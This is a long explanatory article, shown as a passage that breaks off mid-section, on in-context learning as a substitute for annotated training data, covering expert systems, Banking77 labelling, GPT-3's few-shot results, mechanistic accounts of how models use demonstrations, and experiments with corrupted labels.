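# In-context learning as knowledge engineering: using demonstrations in place of annotated training data

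## From expert rules and annotated data to examples in a prompt

In-context learning is a way to get a language model to do a task by putting worked examples of the task in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a large body of writing. Each worked example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with the output the user wants. The prompt ends with the query, the new input for the model to answer. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, so the demonstrations affect its output only while they remain in the prompt.

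The use of demonstrations in place of annotated training data spread after 2020. Before then, someone who wanted a machine to sort complaint letters or read medical test results had two main options. They could get the rules from an expert and write them down for a program to apply, or they could pay people to label thousands of inputs with the right answers and train a model on them.

### Rules from experts

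Programs of the first kind, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, were called expert systems. Knowledge engineering originally meant building these systems, which involved eliciting what experts know, putting it in a form that a machine can apply, and then testing and maintaining it. The term "knowledge engineering" comes from the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. According to Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, his colleague Donald Michie had called the Stanford work "epistemological engineering" in 1968, and Feigenbaum wanted a term that was easier to pronounce.

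One of Feigenbaum's examples is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. All its knowledge of the subject was in 55 IF–THEN rules. One rule is roughly that if the patient has at least mild airway obstruction and at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume exceed their predicted values by set margins, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1) that the disease is emphysema. A separate component, the inference engine, started with a possible conclusion and looked for rules whose THEN part supported it. It then checked each IF condition against the patient's data or tried to establish the condition through other rules.

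To get the rules, the engineers chose 100 cases that spanned the varieties of disease and worked through them with a lung physiologist. They added rules to the program as the knowledge emerged, then ran more cases to find errors. The gaps and contradictions sometimes surprised or frustrated the expert. The engineers then tested PUFF on 150 cases they had not used to build it. Its readings agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of these cases, depending on the disease and on whether a severity one degree off counted as a match. The work took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of engineering, though the engineers saved some labour by reusing the inference engine of MYCIN, an earlier program that diagnosed infections.

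Larger systems were harder to build. Feigenbaum already called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem", because much expertise consists of good guesses and good practice that no textbook records, and the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that interviews typically yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. At three a day, a thousand rules would take one person about a year and a half. Allen, Stork and Groth (2023) recount in *Knowledge Engineering using Large Language Models* that by the early 1990s such systems had proved expensive to maintain and hard to adapt when requirements changed. Feigenbaum (1993), in *Tiger in a Cage*, still judged that expert systems often performed at a world-class level, but in narrow areas.

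### Annotated data and training

Quinlan got around the bottleneck by asking people for examples and letting a program find the rule. His 1986 article illustrates this with a table of 14 Saturday mornings, listing each morning's outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and marking whether it suits some activity. His program, ID3, calculates how much knowing each attribute would reduce the uncertainty about the mark. Outlook reduces it most, by 0.246 bits out of 0.940, so ID3 splits the table by outlook and then treats each part the same way until all the mornings in each part have the same mark. Quinlan observed that the examples might come from old records or from an expert who had picked out instructive cases, including rare ones. If two examples have identical descriptions but different marks, no rule based on those descriptions can separate them.

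Supervised training on annotated data follows the same scheme on a larger scale. Annotated data, or labelled data, are inputs to which people have attached the correct outputs. A project usually starts with written guidelines that define each label and settle borderline cases. Two or more annotators then label the same trial batch without conferring, and the organisers check how far they agree. Since annotators will sometimes agree by luck, a common measure is Cohen's kappa,

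κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Two people who agree on 80 per cent of items have a kappa of 0.60 if there are two equally common labels, and of about 0.80 if there are 77. A low figure sends the organisers back to the guidelines. After that come the full labelling effort and the division of the results into a training set, a development set for choosing between versions of the system, and a test set that the team uses only to measure the final choice.

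Training then fits a model to the training set. In the years before 2020, the usual method was fine-tuning, which starts from a language model already trained on general text. For each annotated pair of input x and output y, it adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower −log p(y | x), which raises the probability that the model gives to the annotators' answer.

*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Banking77, a dataset of 13,083 customer messages to a bank. Each message is labelled with one of 77 intents, meaning what the customer wants or is asking about. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77* lists 10,003 messages for training and 3,080 for testing. Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, on different amounts of the training data. With 10 messages per intent, 770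 in all, it classified 83.4 per cent of the test messages correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.0 per cent with 30 messages per intent and 93.7 per cent with the full training set. Going from 770 labelled messages to the full set therefore took more than 9,000 additional labels and raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Some of the labels are themselves disputable. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, investigated why their classifier kept confusing certain intents. They flagged messages whose label was improbable according to a model trained on the rest of the data, and pairs of messages with nearly the same meaning but different labels. Together the two searches flagged 1,428 training messages, or 14 per cent. One of these, "How long will it take for me to get my card?", is labelled card_arrival while a near-paraphrase is labelled card_delivery_estimate, an example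 of Quinlan's limit in practice. When Ying and Thomas removed the flagged messages, their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2 to 92.4 per cent, but part of that rise must come from an easier test, since they removed the difficult messages from the test data too. Not every flagged label is wrong, either. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used one of the same detection methods on ten popular test sets, and human reviewers confirmed 51 per cent of the suspected errors. The estimated error rate still averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten sets.

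### Examples in a prompt

A language model can be given the same banking task without a training set. The prompt below uses four of the 77 intent names from Banking77, with invented messages.

```
Sort each message to the bank by intent. Use one of these intents:
card_arrival, card_delivery_estimate, top_up_failed, top_up_reverted

Message: You posted my new card last week and I still don't have it.
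Intent: card_arrival

Message: If I order a card today, when should I expect it?
Intent: card_delivery_estimate

Message: I tried to add money to my account and it wouldn't go through.
Intent: top_up_failed

Message: My top-up was in my balance this morning and now it has gone.
Intent: top_up_reverted

Message: I ordered a card ten days ago. Where is it?
Intent:
```

The first two lines are an instruction. Four demonstrations follow, one for each intent, and then the query, whose right answer is card_arrival. The intents form two similar pairs. In the first, a message about a card already on its way belongs under card_arrival, and a question about how long delivery takes belongs under card_delivery_estimate. The second pair separates top-ups (payments into the account) that fail at the outset from those that go through and are then reversed.

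Without its four demonstrations, this prompt would be zero-shot. A few-shot prompt has a handful of demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. The number is limited by the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt writer can invent the demonstrations or choose them from a candidate pool, a set of examples that already have answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, classifies zero-shot prompting as in-context learning, but the narrower definition, which requires at least one demonstration, suits the question of what demonstrations contribute.

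Research prompts look much like this one. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) shows a Banking77 prompt with three demonstrations, each a customer's message with its intent on the line below. *TRACER* (2026) used a zero-shot prompt that gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 one sentence of instruction and the list of all 77 intents.

Formally, let the demonstrations be the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ). The prediction is the output y that maximises

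p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, query).

The predicted answer is the one the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the whole prompt. Fine-tuning also chooses the most probable y, but it uses the examples beforehand to update the weights. With in-context learning, the examples are part of the prompt, so they appear to the right of the bar.

Comparing the probabilities of whole answers tends to favor short ones, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose each word is one token. A two-word intent whose words each have probability 0.5 scores 0.25, while a six-word intent whose words each have probability 0.75 scores only 0.18. One remedy is to compare the average log-probability per token. Another is to let the model write its answer. This approximates the rule if the model always picks a very likely next token, but the answer may not be on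 the list. In the *TRACER* experiment on a second dataset, with 150 intents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced seven labels that were not on the list, including "pause_music".

### What GPT-3 did with demonstrations

Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI brought this method to wide attention with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on dozens of tasks without fine-tuning. Its context window was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations of a typical task. For multiple-choice tasks, they scored each candidate answer by its probability after the demonstrations, usually averaged per token.

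"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned systems on three sets of factual questions. The strongest of these systems also searched an index of 21 million documents for each answer, while GPT-3 had only its weights and the prompt.

| Percentage correct | No demonstrations | One | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
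| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned system on TriviaQA but scored well below it on Natural Questions. Demonstrations helped most on WebQuestions, where they nearly tripled the score. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions there, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on, and that the demonstrations helped it adapt.

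On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of language understanding, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. A version of BERT fine-tuned on about 125,000 annotated examples averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system 89.0. GPT-3 failed at one of the tasks, WiC, in which the system must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, while the fine-tuned BERT scored 69.6 and the best system 76.1. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings of the prompt, and none did well.

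Two other results from Brown and colleagues suggest what demonstrations convey. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but a language model given only the passage has no indication that exactly one word should follow, and may continue with a longer sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent without demonstrations, 72.5 with one, and 86.4 with several in the form of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Another test asked the model to restore words whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". Its score rose from 3.7 per cent with no demonstrations to 21.7 with one and 37.9 with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took this second result as a sign that GPT-3 learns some tasks from the prompt, but they defined in-context learning broadly enough to include recognising a task already met in training.

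The SuperGLUE experiment used more labelled data than the figure of 32 demonstrations suggests. Brown and colleagues drew the demonstrations at random from each task's existing training set, which annotators had already labelled. For six of the eight tasks they drew a fresh set for every problem, so the experiment used many more than 32 labelled examples per task, and the score averages over many different prompts. A bank that keeps using one prompt gets the result of a single draw. When a task had a separate development set, Brown and colleagues also used it to choose the number of demonstrations.

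Models have become much better since then. In *RuleChef* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct classified over 98 per cent of 200 Banking77 messages correctly when prompted directly. The messages covered only 25 of the 77 intents, which made the task easier, and someone still had to label them to measure accuracy. Someone also had to decide that card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate were different intents. The old pipeline defined the task, supplied the training examples, and provided a way to check the results. Which of these jobs can a few demonstrations take over?

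## How a model uses demonstrations while it reads the prompt

Because the model's weights are fixed, a demonstration can affect the output only through the calculation that turns the prompt into the next word. Researchers have proposed several accounts of that calculation since 2021. The most detailed, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), traces step by step how three small models label a sentence after reading a few labelled examples. It covers a narrow case, but its result can be used to check the earlier proposals.

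### Attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer gives every token in the prompt a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. Several units, called heads, do this in parallel. Each head gives every token a search vector, a key and a value. (The technical name for the search vector is "query", but it is a different thing from the query at the end of a prompt.) The head compares the current token's search vector with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, which yields a score s for each position. It turns the scores into weights,

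weight on position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ),

mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights always sum to one, so a head that finds no good match must still put its attention somewhere. In many models it goes to the first token of the prompt, known as the attention sink.

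### A lookup table inside the prompt

The prompt below is of the kind that Gao and Gao studied, with invented sentences.

```
The room was clean and the bed was soft -> foo
The train was late and the heating was broken -> bar
Friendly staff and an excellent cake -> foo
The screen cracked within a week -> bar
I would never book this hotel again ->
```

The right answer is "bar". Nothing in the model's training ties "foo" to praise or "bar" to complaints, so the connection has to come from the four demonstrations. Gao and Gao's main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights and 36 layers of 32 heads each.

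The process starts at the label tokens, where the vector at each "foo" or "bar" already identifies the label. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty "writer" heads attend from the label to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class, pleasant or unpleasant, to the label's vector. Each label token then works like an entry in a lookup table, with the class as its key and the label as its value. This prompt produces four entries: pleasant–foo, unpleasant–bar, pleasant–foo, unpleasant–bar.

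At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare that class with the stored keys, attend to the entries that match, and copy their labels. Other heads in the last six layers then use the copied labels to raise the probability of "bar", with help from the feed-forward networks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately).

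Most text contains no demonstrations, and a model that copied an earlier label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Qwen3-4B has a gate that controls the lookup. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 respond when a label token has occurred earlier in the prompt. Later heads collect this signal at the final arrow, where it lowers the readers' attention scores for the attention sink, and their attention moves to the label tokens. When Gao and Gao used four different labels, one strong reader put 91 per cent of its attention on the sink, against 21 per cent when the labels repeated. Accuracy also rose with repetition, from about 20 per cent with one demonstration per class to 60 to 80 per cent with two and 96 per cent with six.

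The readers also give more weight to labels near the end of the prompt. About two dozen "brake" heads counter this by lowering the probability of whichever label came last.

### How Gao and Gao tested the circuit

They scored each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong label, in nats. At a margin of 1 nat, the model gives the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one, and at 2 nats about 7.4 times.

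Most of the experiments used pairs of prompts that were identical, token for token, except in one place. Gao and Gao ran the model on both prompts and inserted the output of chosen heads from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the second run's answer shifted towards the first's, those heads carried information about the difference between the prompts. They also removed heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many prompts, and compared the damage with that from removing randomly chosen heads in the same layers. They chose each set of heads on one batch of prompts and tested it on a fresh batch.

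| Change to Qwen3-4B or its prompt | Effect on margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration's sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 with a new sentence of the same class |
| Output of the two heads that write the new sentence's class, taken from a prompt whose query has the other class | −0.53 | under 0.05 for random pairs |
| Twenty readers removed | −0.74 | +0.02 for random heads |
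| Twenty-four brakes removed | +1.39 | +0.22 for random heads |

The first row shows that the class of the sentence matters far more than its wording, which hardly matters. Gao and Gao patched keys and values independently in the eight sharpest readers. When they swapped foo and bar throughout the prompt, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, towards the new answer, and patching the keys moved it by +0.56 nats, away from it. When they changed a sentence instead, the effect came from the keys (−0.55 nats), not the values (+0.10 nats). Patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole effect of swapping the labels, but Gao and Gao point out that this would happen in any transformer, trained or not, so it only confirms that the code worked.

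They also wrote the lookup as a formula. If a prompt has N demonstrations, n of them in the same class as the query, then the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels should be

m = n·exp(L) / (n·exp(L) + (N − n) + c),

where L is how much higher the head scores a matching label than a non-matching one, and c stands for the pull of the sink and all other tokens. The gate works mainly by shrinking c. With N = 4, n = 2 and L = 1, lowering c from 50 to 2 raises m from 9 to 58 per cent. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations, and these predicted the attention fairly well when each class had only one. With eighteen demonstrations the formula predicted too much attention for over 90 per cent of the heads. One reader gave the matching labels 18 per cent of its attention when there were six of them and 19 per cent when there were nine, so the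 extra demonstrations only divided a nearly fixed amount. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this.

A stricter test kept only the identified heads and replaced the output of all others at the final arrow. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60 per cent of the margin. Further searches expanded the set to 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, which produced a larger margin than the intact model because the omitted heads mostly reduced it. The identified heads are therefore enough to read the table and give the answer. The test does not cover how the model builds the table, since every position before the final arrow ran normally. Evidence for that step comes from the patching experiments. The circuit is spread across many heads. No single head added more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, and removing any single reader caused a loss of at most 0.09 nats.

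### Where the circuit holds

The other two models were Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both store classes and labels at the label tokens and have readers that look them up, though in different heads and layers. Patching twenty readers with outputs from a prompt of the opposite class transferred about 60 per cent of the difference between the prompts in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Removing Llama's brakes together had an even larger effect (+1.90 nats) than removing Qwen's. The gate varies more between models. When no label repeated in the prompt, Llama still gave one of the labels 67 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for Qwen. Removing the repeat-detecting heads weakened the gate signal in all three models, but only Qwen's answers changed as predicted.

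Gao and Gao found the same types of heads in four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the heads identified in the base model still did the lookup in the version trained to follow instructions. However, the full account covers only short sentences, two classes, one-token labels, at most twelve demonstrations, and three base models of 3 to 4 billion weights. It does not cover a Banking77 prompt with 77 intents or tasks that need a written answer. The strongest models in use are also far larger than any tested here.

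Within that scope, demonstrations should work only for classes that the model already computes from the sentence, because the circuit's writers can store no others. Gao and Gao tried rules based on whether a count was odd or even, or on the third letter of a word, and found no simple trace of either property in the model's vectors at the arrow. However many demonstrations they added, the model never learned to apply those labels. When they wrote the missing key into the vectors by hand, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. When the labels were ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food", their meanings influenced the answer about as strongly as the demonstrations did, and most of that influence came from outside the circuit.

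Demonstrations also help on tasks that a lookup cannot solve. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid, gave models a random walk across it as a list of fruits, and asked for the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration was a complete worked case with the fruits rearranged, so copying an earlier answer would not work. Accuracy still rose with the number of demonstrations in all three Qwen3 models tested, which had 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. A simple classifier trained to recover the grid from the model's internal vectors did equally well with and without demonstrations, so the model had already worked out the grid without them. Demonstrations made its predictions depend more on the grid. Erasing the grid information, compared with erasing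 random information, did more harm when the prompt had demonstrations.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier explanation that starts from copying. It defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just occurred again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. The simplest version uses two heads in different layers. The first copies into each token's vector a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

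Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads, which match similar things as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than the use of demonstrations. In models with more than one layer, this improvement jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. After that, the models also made mistakes that copying would cause. For example, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" had already come before "Dursley" twice. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward networks eliminated almost all of the improvement. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had no such removal experiments and relied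 mainly on correlation.

One of their examples resembles Gao and Gao's lookup. In a model with 13 billion weights, they tested an induction head on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to a different category.

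Gao and Gao's readers do the same thing with the class of a whole sentence, and the heads that detect repeated labels are the kind that make up the first half of an induction circuit. This supports the broad version of the proposal for their task. However, a test for literal copying may not find the heads that matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads that scored highest on such a test kept the readers' attention on the sink, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat. How induction heads form during training is clearer, but only in small, simplified settings. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal task in a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

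### Task vectors and function vectors

Another possibility is that the model condenses the demonstrations into a short description of the task and applies it to the query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the real query with an unrelated one ("Plum"), ran the model, and saved the vector that a middle layer produced at the final arrow. Then they gave the model only the real query and an arrow, and inserted the saved vector at the same layer. Across 18 simple tasks and several models with up to 30 billion weights, this kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that demonstrations gave. Without the vector or the demonstrations, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

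The inserted vector could even override demonstrations in the prompt. When the demonstrations changed verbs from the present tense to the past, but the vector came from a task whose answers were in the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located the heads that carry such information. They gave models prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects into one "function vector" per task. Adding this vector to a prompt that had no demonstrations raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and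 a larger set of heads, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These results count only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. A vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences, such as one beginning "When I think of the word".

These experiments used ordinary pretrained models, which makes them stronger evidence than results from networks trained on artificial problems. As in Gao and Gao's work, Todd and colleagues' heads attended mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues' vector is harder to reconcile with that work. It does not depend on the query, so the model should no longer need the demonstrations once it has formed the vector, yet the reader heads go back to the label tokens and choose among them by the class of the new sentence. Gao and Gao regard the signal that their two heads write at the arrow as the same kind of object as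 a task vector, but the resemblance is loose, because the signal gives the class of the query and a task vector describes the task.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. A model already knows capitals and antonyms, so a vector only has to indicate which of these it should produce. The model has to store an arbitrary pairing of classes with "foo" and "bar" somewhere. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers and warned that harder ones might need more than one vector. They also left open how the vector arises. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

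### Inference about which task it is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, approached the question from the training data. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. A biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept, and argue that demonstrations help the model infer it:

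p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model's prediction is an average over all possible concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. If two concepts start out equally likely and each demonstration is four times as probable under one as under the other, the odds after three demonstrations are 64 to 1, and the prediction depends almost entirely on the favoured concept.

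A prompt is also an unnatural document, because a list of names and nationalities jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way that biographies rarely do. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows, if each demonstration adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations remove. The inputs provide some of that evidence too, so longer demonstrations should help even if the labels add nothing. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that a hidden Markov model (a kind of random process) generated the documents, and that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training.

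The experiments used artificial data that met most of these conditions. The data consisted of 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on this data became more accurate with more and longer demonstrations, as predicted. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, and also when the prompt used concepts absent from training. According to the 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, later theorists relaxed several of the assumptions.

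Gao and Gao do not test this account, but it and theirs could both be right, since this one describes what the model computes and theirs describes how. The simplest version, in which the prompt selects a familiar task, fits "foo" and "bar" badly because no training document pairs them with reviews. The concept would have to be more general, such as "the word after the arrow depends on a property of the sentence". The gate resembles an inference of that sort. Gao and Gao trained very small transformers (3.4 million weights) on an artificial version of their task. A gate formed only when the training data included prompts whose labels never repeated and whose answers could not be predicted by looking back, so a repeated label became a sign that looking back would help.

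### Learning by gradient descent inside the model

The most literal reading of the phrase "in-context learning" is that the model trains a small internal model on the demonstrations while it processes them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can do this for linear regression, where the task is to find a matrix W that turns each input xᵢ into its output yᵢ. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes W in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. With N examples and step size η, one step changes W by

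ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀx).

This is attention without the softmax. The key is xᵢ, the value is yᵢ, the query is x, and each known output counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. For the examples 1 → 2 and −1 → −2 with η = 1, the step gives W = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers of this simplified type on many random regression problems, and the layers learned almost exactly these weights. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and their behavior matched an improved variant of gradient descent well. These findings concern small transformers trained only on regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expected them to explain only part of what large models do.

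Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to extending this result to language models. The construction needs matrices for keys and search vectors that are over 99.99 per cent zeros, and those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, have far fewer. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples also gives the same result regardless of their order, while language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations. The argument about order does not rule out versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time. But Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on a set of examples changed its output probabilities differently from giving it the same examples as demonstrations.

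Gao and Gao found no step in their circuit that resembles a gradient update. The two accounts are still closer than their names suggest, because one gradient step from zero is itself a lookup, a sum of known outputs weighted by similarity, and the reader heads compute something close to that. Learning in the stronger sense would need further steps that correct the errors left by earlier ones, using the term Wxᵢ − yᵢ. Nobody has yet shown a circuit that does this with demonstrations in a language model trained on ordinary text.

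## What a demonstration teaches

A demonstration conveys at least four things. In the bank prompt shown earlier, the demonstrations set the format of the answer, which is one intent name and nothing else. They show some of the possible labels and the kind of input to expect, which is short, informal messages about cards and payments. They also show how inputs map to labels, such as which messages count as card_arrival and which as card_delivery_estimate.

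An instruction could supply the format and the list of labels, and unlabelled messages could show what the inputs look like. Only the mapping from inputs to labels needs someone who knows the right answers. If demonstrations help mainly by conveying the format, labels and inputs, a prompt writer needs hardly any annotation.

### Demonstrations with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by corrupting one part of the demonstrations at a time. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (six for the two largest models). Each prompt had 16 demonstrations picked at random from the dataset's training data. They scored the candidate answers in two ways. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the query, and the channel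 method chooses the label that makes the query most probable.

"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" removed the mapping between inputs and labels by replacing each correct label with one picked at random from the task's label set. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most set-ups, the models still did much better than with no demonstrations.

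With two possible labels, about eight of the 16 random labels will be correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on tasks laid out as demonstrations, still kept 92 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97 per cent of the benefit on multiple choice but lost nearly ten points on classification.

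The other three parts mattered more:

- **Kind of input.** Random sentences from an unrelated collection, in place of the real inputs, lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- **Labels.** Random English words in place of the task's labels cost the direct method 5 to 16 points. The channel method lost at most 2, probably because it never has to produce a label.
- **Format.** Prompts that listed only inputs, or only labels, did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse.

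MetaICL kept 95 per cent of its gain on classification when the demonstrations were random sentences with labels drawn at random from the right set. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the mapping from inputs to labels in their original training, for instance by associating favourable reviews with the word "positive", and that demonstrations mostly prompted them to use it. They warned that in-context learning may therefore fail on a task whose mapping the model does not already have. They also suggested pairing unlabelled inputs with random labels to get most of the benefit without any annotation.

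### When the right labels matter

Averages over many datasets hide how much correct labels matter on some of them. Min and colleagues themselves found a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for GPT-J on a financial sentiment dataset. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that the same model's accuracy on a hate-speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels.

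They proposed two measures. For the first, they varied the percentage s of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy y:

y = β₀ + β₁s.

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. Its average over 17 classification datasets was as high as 0.309. At that value, accuracy falls by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, or about 31 points from all labels correct to all labels wrong. On individual datasets, β₁ ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

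The second measure is the share of the benefit that depends on the labels being right:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

If a model scores 50 per cent with no demonstrations, 62 with random labels and 70 with correct ones, the ratio is 8/20, or 0.4. The ratio also varied widely between datasets.

Part of the variation arises because, where the sensitivity was below 0.1, the models struggled to beat guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could do little further harm. This matters for the earlier result because Min and colleagues noted that three of their models, scored by the direct method, did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Averaging over such cases makes labels look less important than they are on tasks the model can do.

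More demonstrations raised the sensitivity to label corruption, and a fuller description of the task lowered it without hurting accuracy. Corrupting the labels of an unbalanced dataset also changes how often each label appears, which could have confounded the results. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on such datasets with balanced demonstrations, and the average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights.

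### Recognising a task and learning one

Two abilities could produce these mixed results. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call them task recognition and task learning. With task recognition alone, the model works out from the inputs and the labels which familiar task this is, and then relies on what it already knows. The pairing adds nothing, which they write as

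p(y | query, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | query, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

The right-hand side has the same inputs and labels but omits which label went with which input. Task learning is the ability to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels using the pairs.

Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning on 16 classification datasets with models from three families: GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, a model can rely only on recognition. To isolate learning, they removed the wording that described the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reshuffled for each prompt. In the bank's case, card_arrival might become "2" in one prompt and "0" in the next.

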